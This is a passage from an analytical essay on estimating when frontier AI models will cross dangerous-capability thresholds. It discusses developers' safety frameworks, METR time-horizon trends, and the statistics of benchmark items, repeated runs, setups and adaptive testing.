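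In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that developers rarely explain which results would change their minds. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was below the threshold and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman observes that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. He makes the same complaint about OpenAI, which reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but did not explain how it knew they couldn't already do so.

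Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, share some of these concerns but largely defend the decision on Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Low scores would have been reassuring, but high scores were ambiguous because the tests omit much of the practical work. They thought the precaution was justified because the danger was plausible and the tests couldn't rule it out.

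They were less satisfied with the published thresholds. In one of Anthropic's uplift trials, the group with only the internet averaged 25%, so one of the thresholds, a fivefold improvement, would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not specify the range of scores. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could meet that threshold, however capable it was.

I think the objection to unexplained rules is stronger than the objection to cautious ones. A developer can reasonably act on a 2.5% chance of a crossing, but outsiders can't interpret the date unless they know that this is the rule.

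### Away from binary thresholds

Eleven months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, passed the threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied strong safeguards to the model as a precaution.

The threshold for automating AI research was similarly hard to judge. Anthropic had planned to rule out a crossing if a model scored below certain levels on its benchmarks, but by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company relied instead on its impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that existing or near-future tools would let the model fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought that sufficiently powerful tools would. Their unanimous answer is weaker evidence than 16 independent observations would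 be, because they are colleagues who use the same model in similar ways.

Anthropic responded partly by making the date less important. Beginning with Opus 4.6, it wrote a sabotage risk report for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy log that it did not want to rely solely on subjective assessments of whether a model had crossed.

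Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. The old version tied each threshold to a required set of safeguards. Under the new one, the company must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it puts more weight on an overall risk assessment, which it publishes every three to six months. Each assessment gives a level of risk. For example, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". In its August 2026 report, it links the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

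Anthropic (2026) gives the difficulty of measurement as one reason for the rewrite. Preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slow laboratory trials did not settle the question either. The company could adopt safeguards despite this doubt, but the doubt weakened its case that other companies and governments should act.

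Besides measurement, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the highest levels that a single company might be unable to provide, so better tests alone would not have kept the old policy in place.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", and replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

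A graded assessment can show doubt that a yes-or-no verdict hides, but it doesn't give a date for the crossing. Some findings are still yes-or-no. Anthropic concluded, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds for weapons or for automated research.

### Alert thresholds below the critical level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the safety margin into a separate, lower alert threshold. A model that reaches this threshold may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so an alert leads to a closer examination and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. In April 2026, the company also added "tracked" capability levels for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels.

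The invented test shows how low an alert threshold has to be. Suppose the critical level is 50% and assessments are three months apart. The evaluators want a 95% chance of an alert at the last assessment before the frontier reaches 50%, when the true score is 33%. With 50 items, they have to set the alert at 11 solved items, or 22%, which the frontier reaches 5.5 months before the crossing. Three of those months allow for progress between assessments, and the other 2.5 allow for measurement error. With 1,000 items, they could set the alert at about 31%, which the frontier reaches only 3.5 months before the crossing.

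Anthropic's early policy had a similar buffer, a factor of six in scale. If scale means effective computing power, which grows ninefold in the company's example of a baseline year, the buffer equals about ten months of growth. But in 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, and that it had relied on observations and rough estimates instead.

A model can reach an alert threshold without crossing the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro both reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company found that both were below the critical level. When Google DeepMind can't rule out a crossing, it puts the model in a separate category and applies safeguards accordingly. It initially put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further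 analysis that the model had not reached the critical level. An analyst who had recorded the first announcement as a crossing would have had to withdraw the date.

Stein-Perlman complains that Google DeepMind, too, does not disclose its exact thresholds or what would change its mind. Google argues that risk assessment is still a developing science, so its judgments will often be partly subjective. Google allows itself to move an alert threshold if faster progress has made the buffer too small, or if a model that triggered an alert turns out to be far from the critical level.

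That flexibility is sensible for managing risk, but it makes alert dates hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the weapons alert under the old framework, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under a revised one that Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Such revisions can move a recorded crossing by months without any change in the models, so evaluators need to reassess older models under the new definition before comparing their dates.

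## Projecting a crossing that has not happened yet

When no model has come near a threshold, an analyst can estimate the crossing date only by extending the trend beyond the latest scores. The estimated date depends on how capable the latest models are, how fast capability has been rising, and whether it will keep rising at that pace. Noise in past scores affects estimates of the first two, but not whether the pace will last.

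### Errors in level and pace

If the threshold is D doublings above the current time horizon and each doubling takes τ days, the crossing is D × τ days away. When the errors in D and τ are small and independent:

variance of the date ≈ (τ × standard error of D)² + (D × standard error of τ)²

The first term comes from error in the level and does not depend on the distance to the threshold. The second comes from error in the pace and is proportional to the square of that distance.

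Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured horizon of 320 minutes. Five doublings would bring that to 171 hours, close to the 167 hours that METR counts as a month of work. At 131 days per doubling, the crossing would come 655 days after the model's release, in September 2027. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives 535 to 805 days, or May 2027 to February 2028. That 270-day range assumes that the 320-minute measurement is exact. The interval around Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 doublings wide, which alone gives a range of 275 days at 131 days per doubling.

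| Doublings ahead | Range from level (days) | Range from pace (days) | Both, if independent (days) | Both, if they move together (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 54 | 280 | 329 |
| 2 | 275 | 108 | 295 | 383 |
| 5 | 275 | 270 | 385 | 545 |
| 10 | 275 | 540 | 606 | 815 |

The last column matters because the two errors probably have a common cause. If METR's long tasks are too easy for their stated length, the newest models look too capable and the trend looks too steep. Both errors make the projected date too early.

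METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a similar example. A month-long horizon was then about eight doublings beyond that of OpenAI's o1, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The crossing would come 0.6 years later than that if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

### Errors that more models remove

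Adding models to a trend reduces some errors but not others. Suppose that in the invented test, the models come out at even intervals from month 0 to month 12, run-to-run error and item-sampling error are equally large, and an unlucky choice of items shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. The next table gives the date spread, calculated by the delta method, for a threshold in the middle of the record and for one that the frontier reaches only in month 18.7.

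| Models | 50% threshold, same 50 items (months) | 50% threshold, fresh items (months) | 95% threshold, same 50 items (months) | 95% threshold, fresh items (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

Adding more models averages out run-to-run error, which is independent for each model, but not the item-sampling error they share when they all take the same test. That shared error leaves a spread of 3.4 months in the projected crossing date, however many models the analyst adds.

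With only five models, though, reusing the items gives a better projection for the 95% threshold, because that date depends mostly on the pace, which doesn't change when all models shift equally. Fresh items are better for the 50% threshold, where the level matters more. The delta method also doesn't show how lopsided the uncertainty is. With five models and fresh items, Fieller's interval for the 95% crossing runs from month 15.6 to month 24.6, so it extends almost twice as far after the true date as before it.

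METR gives every model the same tasks, so its researchers were more confident in the slope of their first trend than in any single model's time horizon. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either side, while single horizons were uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

Intervals that leave out the shared error can be too narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects when METR's horizons will reach a workday, a workweek, a work month and a work year. Its bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, and the paper acknowledges that they leave out uncertainty in METR's task sample. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, all 10,000 resamples would contain the same error, and the bands would be one doubling time too early but no wider. METR's own interval for the doubling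 time comes from resampling tasks and runs but not models, so it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models.

Shared errors that grow with task length change the slope. Suppose METR's time estimates are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon. The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would then be 5.5 doublings apart instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 155 days instead of 131. The month-long threshold would be six doublings away instead of five. The crossing would come 274 days later, more than twice the delay from the level error alone.

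This is a real possibility, because METR has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks. In a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa credits Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimated task lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa is less worried about the long-run trend. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would barely change a slope fitted across the whole range. This argument is weaker for a trend that begins in 2023 and covers far fewer doublings. ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their times would understate how much harder those tasks are.

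### Four curves through the same data

So far the trend has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a constant doubling time. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested whether METR's data favor that shape over others. Moss's statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, which depends on the task's length plus a random amount. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

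- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic curve, on which growth accelerates
- a power law, which can accelerate or slow down
- an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling

All four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as no real difference. The dates they project for a 50% success rate differ much more. The next table leaves out the S-curve because it almost never reaches either threshold. The 125-year threshold represents the point at which AI could fully automate programming, a milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

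| Curve | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

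For the one-month horizon, the crossing dates projected from the straight line and the quadratic curve are 10 months apart, less than the 14-month width of the straight line's interval. For the 125-year horizon, they are 31 months apart and the straight line's interval is 28 months wide, so an analyst who reports only that interval leaves out an uncertainty from the choice of curve that is at least as large.

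The straight-line date for one month is also a year later than the September 2027 date in the earlier example, although both use a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The gap, equal to 2.8 doublings, must therefore come from the starting level or from the number of hours that count as a month. It shows how much an undefined threshold can shift a projected date.

Moss considers all these intervals too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from where it started, so they contain almost no information about it.

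Kwa replied that METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the alternatives would fit the early years badly. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores differed by only about 3 points, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

Korenblit, a data science student, later added uncertainty in the human times and tried a line with one bend. The bend fit best in early 2024, and progress was much faster afterwards. Model averaging gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest, though Korenblit calls this a lean, since the two fit almost equally well. The choice greatly affects a projection, because an analyst should discard the slower years before 2024 only if they believe in the bend.

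### Two definitions of 80% success

Moss's other criticism concerns thresholds that require 80% success. A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, while a "marginal" one is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task. The two agree at 50%, where unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance, but they differ at 80%, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points while a very hard one can lower it by up to 80.

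| Curve | Delay for the one-month threshold under the marginal definition (months) | Delay for the 125-year threshold (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 11 | 10 |
| Power law | 14 | 12 |

Moss's summary figure of at most a year is roughly right for the accelerating curves but too low for the straight line. On a straight line, a change of definition acts like any other error in the level and delays every threshold crossing by the same amount.

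Moss originally wrote that METR reports something close to the typical horizon. Kwa disagreed because hard tasks already pull METR's curves down, and because METR never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at each length, which calculating the typical horizon would require. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the projected crossing is 6 months earlier with the typical horizon than with METR's, and 13 months later with the marginal horizon.

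Alexander Barry, the statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is right. But his model, which uses it, gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's are about eight times shorter. Barry's figures came from the older task suite, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large corresponds to about a year and a half on the trend. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, it looks surprisingly hard for a one-hour task. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

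Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon but doubted that it is the marginal one, since METR does not explicitly average over the variation in difficulty. Barry's explanation seems plausible, and more timed human attempts could test it. Until someone runs that test, the projected crossing date for an 80% threshold has an extra uncertainty of a year or more that the date for a 50% threshold does not.

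### How earlier projections have fared

Once enough time has passed, a projected date can also be used to test the method that produced it. METR's 2025 paper projected that models would reach a month-long horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A 40-hour horizon is two doublings shorter, so the same trend would have reached it in spring 2028. Faisal reported that recent models were already finishing tasks of about a work week in November 2026, which is roughly 17 months ahead of that trend.

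Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, because the old horizons would have had to be too short by 2.5 doublings, or a factor of almost six. The pace changed, so the estimate from the longer record was out of date, even though it was more precise than an estimate from recent models alone. METR's researchers had noted that the trend in 2024 and 2025 alone pointed to a month-long horizon around 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on seven frontier models.

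The January 2026 trend did better over a shorter distance. Opus 4.5 was 2.9 doublings short of 40 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches 40 hours in December 2026, with a range from October 2026 to March 2027 based on the interval for the doubling time. The models METR measured had reached about that level by November 20 at the latest. This is a loose test, because METR had changed its tasks again and "about a work week" is not a precise horizon.

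Projections of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) estimated doubling times of about 4 months from models released in 2024 and 2025, and 3 months from the 2025 models alone. Its author expected the old 7-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such return yet, and is just below Moss's 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the straight line. Progress may be accelerating, but a different set of tasks could produce the same difference.

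If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month around the middle of 2027, a year before the early end of METR's original interval.

### When evaluation noise is the smaller part

Suppose evaluators knew the current doubling time, but each future doubling might be 10% shorter or longer than the one before. The 10% figure is invented, and it is small compared with the change of pace around 2024. The next table treats it as a 95% range and compares it with the measurement errors.

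| Doublings ahead | Range from measured level and pace (days) | Range from future changes in pace (days) | Share of the variance from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 295 | 26 | 99% |
| 5 | 385 | 263 | 68% |
| 10 | 606 | 1,235 | 19% |

Most of the uncertainty in the projected date comes from measurement error for near thresholds and from possible changes in pace for distant ones. The two contribute equally a little beyond six doublings, or about two and a quarter years at 131 days per doubling. If the pace could change more than assumed here, they become equal at fewer doublings. For a threshold five doublings away, for instance, a return from 3.5-month to 7-month doublings would lengthen the wait from 17.5 months to 35 months.

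METR's projection extended about six and a half doublings beyond o3. Its researchers varied the tasks, the runs, the models, the human times and the details of the analysis, with 10,000 random changes for each, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. They too attributed most of their uncertainty to questions this exercise left out, namely whether the trend would change and whether success on their tasks would carry over to real work.

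The trend in time horizons could speed up or slow down. Training models to act as agents might keep speeding it up, or might be a one-time gain. Limits on computing power could slow it, and AI that helps with AI research could accelerate it. An AI able to do every task that expert humans can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before then. Nobody can tell from past scores how soon that would begin. METR notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the predicted date of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. For comparison, a tenfold error in every horizon would move a date by about 14 months.

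Better measurement can still change long-range forecasts, because they start from the measured level of AI capability and the measured pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for that automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's switch to its larger task suite was one reason for the change, and others included results for new models and revised judgments.

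More long tasks would narrow the estimate of the current level, and more human attempts would reduce the uncertainty about task lengths and help settle the dispute over 80% success. Retesting old models would measure the past pace more precisely but would do less to show whether the trend bends or curves, because few models have advanced the frontier (METR's larger suite covered 11 of them when it was introduced) and retesting can't increase that number.

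## How much larger suites, repeated runs and better test design remove

An evaluator who wants to narrow the range of possible crossing dates can add test items, repeat the runs, vary the setup or choose items that reveal more about a model. Each removes one part of the error and leaves the rest, so its value depends on how large the other parts are.

### Combining the three errors

The date spread is 3.92 standard errors of the score (1.96 on each side) divided by the pace. With n items, J setups and K runs per item under each setup:

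date spread = (3.92 / pace) × √(V/n + R/(nJK) + S/J)

V, R and S are the variances between items, runs and setups. The V/n term drops out if the target is performance on a fixed test, and the S/J term drops out if the threshold is defined for a specific setup.

The first table leaves out setup error. It uses a 50% threshold on the invented test and splits the variance of a single result equally between items and runs. In measured results, runs usually account for less than half of that variance, so repeating runs will often reduce the spread for a population target less than the table suggests. All spreads are in months.

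| Items | Population, 1 run | Population, 5 runs | Population, unlimited runs | Fixed test, 1 run | Fixed test, 5 runs | Fixed test, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

For a population target, the column for unlimited runs shows the smallest spread that repeated runs can achieve at each test size. Five runs achieve most of the possible reduction. With 50 items, they reduce the spread by 1.1 months, and unlimited further runs would reduce it by only another 0.3, to 3.4 months. A single run on 100 items would also give a spread of 3.4 months.

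The next table shows the spread for a population target, again assuming that the threshold allows any reasonable setup and that the standard deviation between setups is 3 points.

| Items | One setup, 1 run | One setup, 5 runs | One setup, unlimited runs | Five setups, 1 run in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
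| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With one setup, the setup error exceeds the other two errors combined once the test has more than (V + R/K)/S items. This threshold is 278 items with one run each, or 139 with unlimited runs. For a single run, it would fall to 25 items if the standard deviation between setups were 10 points, and rise to 2,500 if it were 1 point. When the test is fixed but the setup is unspecified, setup error is already the larger source of error after three passes through 50 items, and further passes only bring the spread closer to 2.0 months.

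The last column suggests that an evaluator who already plans five runs per item can reduce the spread by using a different prompt or token budget for each run. On 1,000 items, this cuts the spread from 2.2 months to 1.2 without adding runs. The advantage is smaller if the setups need different scaffolds, because each new scaffold takes engineering time.

### Why halving the spread takes four times as many items

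Lucky and unlucky results on individual items partly cancel, so the error in the share of items solved shrinks with the square root of the number of items. On the invented test, cutting the spread by a factor of four, from 2.4 months to 0.6, would take 16 times as many items, or 3,200 instead of 200.

Setup error increases the number of items needed to narrow the spread. With one setup and one run per item, halving the 50-item test's 5.2-month spread takes 435 items, nearly nine times as many. Adding more items cannot halve it again, to 1.3 months, because setup error alone contributes 2.0 months.

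Thresholds at high success rates need still more tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, close to the 299 successes in a row that would rule out a 1% failure rate. Five bands, each covering a fourfold range of lengths, would span one minute to 17 hours and require about 1,500 tasks, compared with 228 in METR's January suite.

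Those tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

With 300 items, the invented test would date a 99% crossing with a spread of 9.8 months. It would take about 1,260 items to reduce that spread to 4.8 months, the same as 50 items give at a 50% threshold.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

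Mustahsan and colleagues work out the best split between items and repeated runs when the evaluator pays only for runs. If the total number of runs is fixed, the run part of the variance is fixed too, and only the item part depends on the split. The evaluator should therefore run as many different items as possible and repeat them only when there are no new ones left. If the item variance is five times the run variance, 400 runs spread over 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 items. One run on each of 400 items gives a standard error 47% lower than the 100-item design.

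This advice suits someone who samples from a large existing benchmark. For new items, the cost of making them changes the answer. If an item costs a to make and a run costs b, a budget buys n = budget/(a + bK) items. Substituting this into (V + R/K)/n shows that the evaluator has to minimize:

(V + R/K)(a + bK) = Va + Rb + VbK + Ra/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

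best K = √((R/V) × (a/b))

Items that cost a hundred times as much as runs therefore justify ten runs each if V and R are equal.

Published prices show how large the ratio can be. Lee reports that METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR typically uses four attempts, which cost at least $1,600 for an eight-hour task. Neither figure includes the cost of writing and checking the task.

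Runs are much cheaper. For *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the median cost per task was $3.26 and the range was $0.08 to $32. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives $350 to $500 for an average run of the full benchmark, or at most a dollar for each of its 500 tasks.

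| Cost of an item | Cost of a run | Best K, equal item and run parts | Best K, run part 20% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (it already exists) | any | 1 | 1 |
| $1,600 | $3.26 | 22 | 11 |
| $1,600 | $32 | 7 | 4 |
| $8,000 | $32 | 16 | 8 |

The last row probably overstates the best number of runs, because an agent will use far more tokens on a month-long task than on fixing a software bug.

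The spread changes little if an evaluator misses the best number of runs per item. Suppose the budget is $100,000, each item costs $1,600 and each run of an item costs $32. On the invented test, seven runs on each of 54 items give a spread of 3.5 months, three runs on 58 items give 3.6 months, and twenty runs on 44 items give 3.7 months. Only a single run per item is clearly worse, with 61 items giving 4.3 months. Four times the budget would roughly halve the smallest spread, to 1.7 months.

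The evaluator pays for the items once but pays for runs every time a new model comes out. If the test is used on ten models, each run per item costs ten times as much in total as it would for one model, and the best number of runs per item falls from seven to about two. Evaluators who expect to test many models should therefore spend a larger share of their budget on items than they would for a single model.

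### Items near the threshold's difficulty

So far, the evaluator has drawn items at random. Some items reveal much more about a model than others, and item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI model has one ability and each item one difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

A run on an item that the model solves with probability p yields p(1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. That is 0.25 units for an item it solves 50% of the time, 0.09 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

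Ndzomga's filter for agent benchmarks keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the ranking of new agents stayed close to the full-test ranking, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99.

Absolute scores were harder to predict than rankings. When the new agent used a scaffold that was missing from the earlier data, even the best of the selection methods that Ndzomga tried explained only 65% of the variance in full-test scores on average, compared with 90% when the data included agents with any scaffold. A capability threshold is an absolute level, so good rankings alone are not enough to date a crossing. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for absolute claims or for tests with few tasks of medium difficulty. Only 4 of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, passed the filter, and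 no tasks would pass in a new hazard test that every model fails.

To see what the method could achieve under favorable conditions, suppose the invented test has a bank of 200 items, the evaluator knows each item's exact difficulty from earlier models' results, and the Rasch model is correct. If success rates follow Wang's Beta distribution, about 52 of the items have success rates between 30% and 70% when the frontier's score is 50%. The next table compares three ways to use the bank, with one run per item.

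| Items run | Date spread, population target (months) |
|---|---|
| 52 at random | 4.7 |
| the 52 of medium difficulty | 3.0 |
| all 200 | 2.4 |

Running a well-chosen quarter of the 200-item bank gives most of the benefit of running all of it, although all 200 items still have to be written. Choosing items well can't reduce the 1.7 months of spread that arise because the bank is only a sample of the wider class of tasks.

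### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier results, usually the one that would give the most information at the current estimate of ability. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tried this on a data-analysis agent that its developers tested many times a week. They had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark over 52 days. They used the first half to estimate question difficulty, then tried to reproduce the full scores in the second half from fewer questions.

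| Method | Average error with 100 questions (points) | Average error with 200 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering all difficulties | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

With 100 questions, the best adaptive method did nearly as well as 200 random ones. At the invented test's pace, its error corresponds to about 10 days instead of 15. The one-ability version had almost no advantage over choosing 100 questions at random, so the gain depended on a more complicated statistical model and on the 287 earlier runs used to fit it. Few evaluators of dangerous capabilities have nearly that many earlier runs. She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to operate.

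Reusing old results for questions whose outcomes rarely changed was less accurate than random selection with the same number of new runs. It would be especially risky near a crossing, when a model may start to solve questions that all its predecessors failed.

The table measures errors against the score from one complete run, which itself contains run-to-run error. If the target is the score on the wider population of questions, the choice of these 519 adds further error. On the invented test, a bank of 519 questions would leave a spread of 1.1 months in the crossing date even if the adaptive test reproduced the full score perfectly.

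Other results suggest that adaptive testing helps most when tests are very short. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that on three tests of whether models refuse requests, about ten adaptive items gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones. By the square-root rule, matching that accuracy would take 15 to 23 random items. With 25 items, errors were only 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of eight benchmarks.

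Ge and colleagues started their adaptive test with a prediction of a new agent's ability, based on the known abilities of its model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, before the agent had run any tasks, this prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. After roughly 40 tasks, the methods were equally good. The prediction requires data on both the model and the scaffold from other combinations, so it can't help with a newly released model, whose threshold crossing is the one in doubt.

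If model and scaffold abilities add up, as the same assumption holds, an analyst can correct for setup error by measuring a scaffold's effect on old models and subtracting it from a new model's score. The additive model predicted results for unseen combinations almost as well as a model fitted to all the data. But in the scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's log-odds by 1.2 and raised Qwen3-32B's by 0.5, so no single scaffold effect fits both. Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well as developers train more models together with their own scaffolds.

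Run-to-run error limits all these methods. Wang argues that analysts should reduce it before they fit item response models, because they can't tell from a few noisy results whether an item is hard or the model was unlucky. An adaptive test with one run per item may also give the model items that are too hard after a lucky success.

Adaptive methods may be more useful for deciding which items to write. *SecProbe* (2026) describes a system that generates cybersecurity tasks for coding agents and aims new ones at the levels of ability that existing tasks measure poorly. Starting from 150 tasks, it reached a set precision by adding 94, compared with 178 and 196 for two methods that lacked this feedback. When writing items is the main expense, needing fewer of them saves more than needing fewer runs. However, the precision applies to ability on the generated tasks, which may differ from the attacks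 that a threshold describes.

### Partial credit

Recording how far a model gets can reveal more than recording whether it finishes. Suppose an attack has five stages, the model has the same chance q of passing each, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is P = q⁵. If the evaluator records only complete successes, each run gives one result about q⁵. If they record the stage at which the model stopped, each run gives a separate result about q for every stage attempted. Comparing the information about q in the two records gives:

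| Chance of completing the attack | All-or-nothing runs that one staged run replaces |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.04 |

Partial credit helps most on hard new test sets where models score close to zero. At a 1% success rate, it roughly halves the run-to-run error for the same number of runs. It hardly helps near a 50% threshold, because completed attacks are already informative there.

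The calculation assumes that all stages are equally hard and that progress on early stages predicts success on later ones. A model that always fails at the last stage would violate these assumptions, and its partial scores would make complete success look closer than it is. Partial credit also does not reduce item-sampling error if all the stages belong to one simulated network.

Finer scores can help on ordinary benchmarks too. *Signal and Noise*, a study of 30 benchmarks and 465 open models, found that a continuous measure such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text) can lead to more reliable decisions than the share of correct answers. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can remove run-to-run error completely by scoring the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. In Miller's example with evenly spread success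 rates, this removes two thirds of the variance, as much as unlimited runs would. The method doesn't work for models that reason at length or act as agents, so it can't be used for most of the tests that matter here.

### Comparison with a reference model

A threshold can also be defined relative to another model, for example "as capable as model X at this kind of attack". The evaluator then runs the new model and X on the same items and measures the difference in their scores. Most of the item-sampling error cancels in that difference, and so does setup error if the setup affects both models equally.

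Miller gives a formula for the number of items that such a comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success rates. R_A and R_B are the run variances of models A and B, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per item. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

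In Miller's first example, there is no run-to-run error and the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a difference of 3 points, or about 16 days of progress on the invented test, still takes 969 items. The second example has run-to-run error and a test of 198 items. Running each item ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from 2.3 months of progress to 1.3.

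Pairing therefore helps mainly when combined with repeated runs. On the 50-item test, unlimited runs could narrow the interval for the gap between two similar models to 2.1 months, compared with 3.4 months for a fixed threshold.

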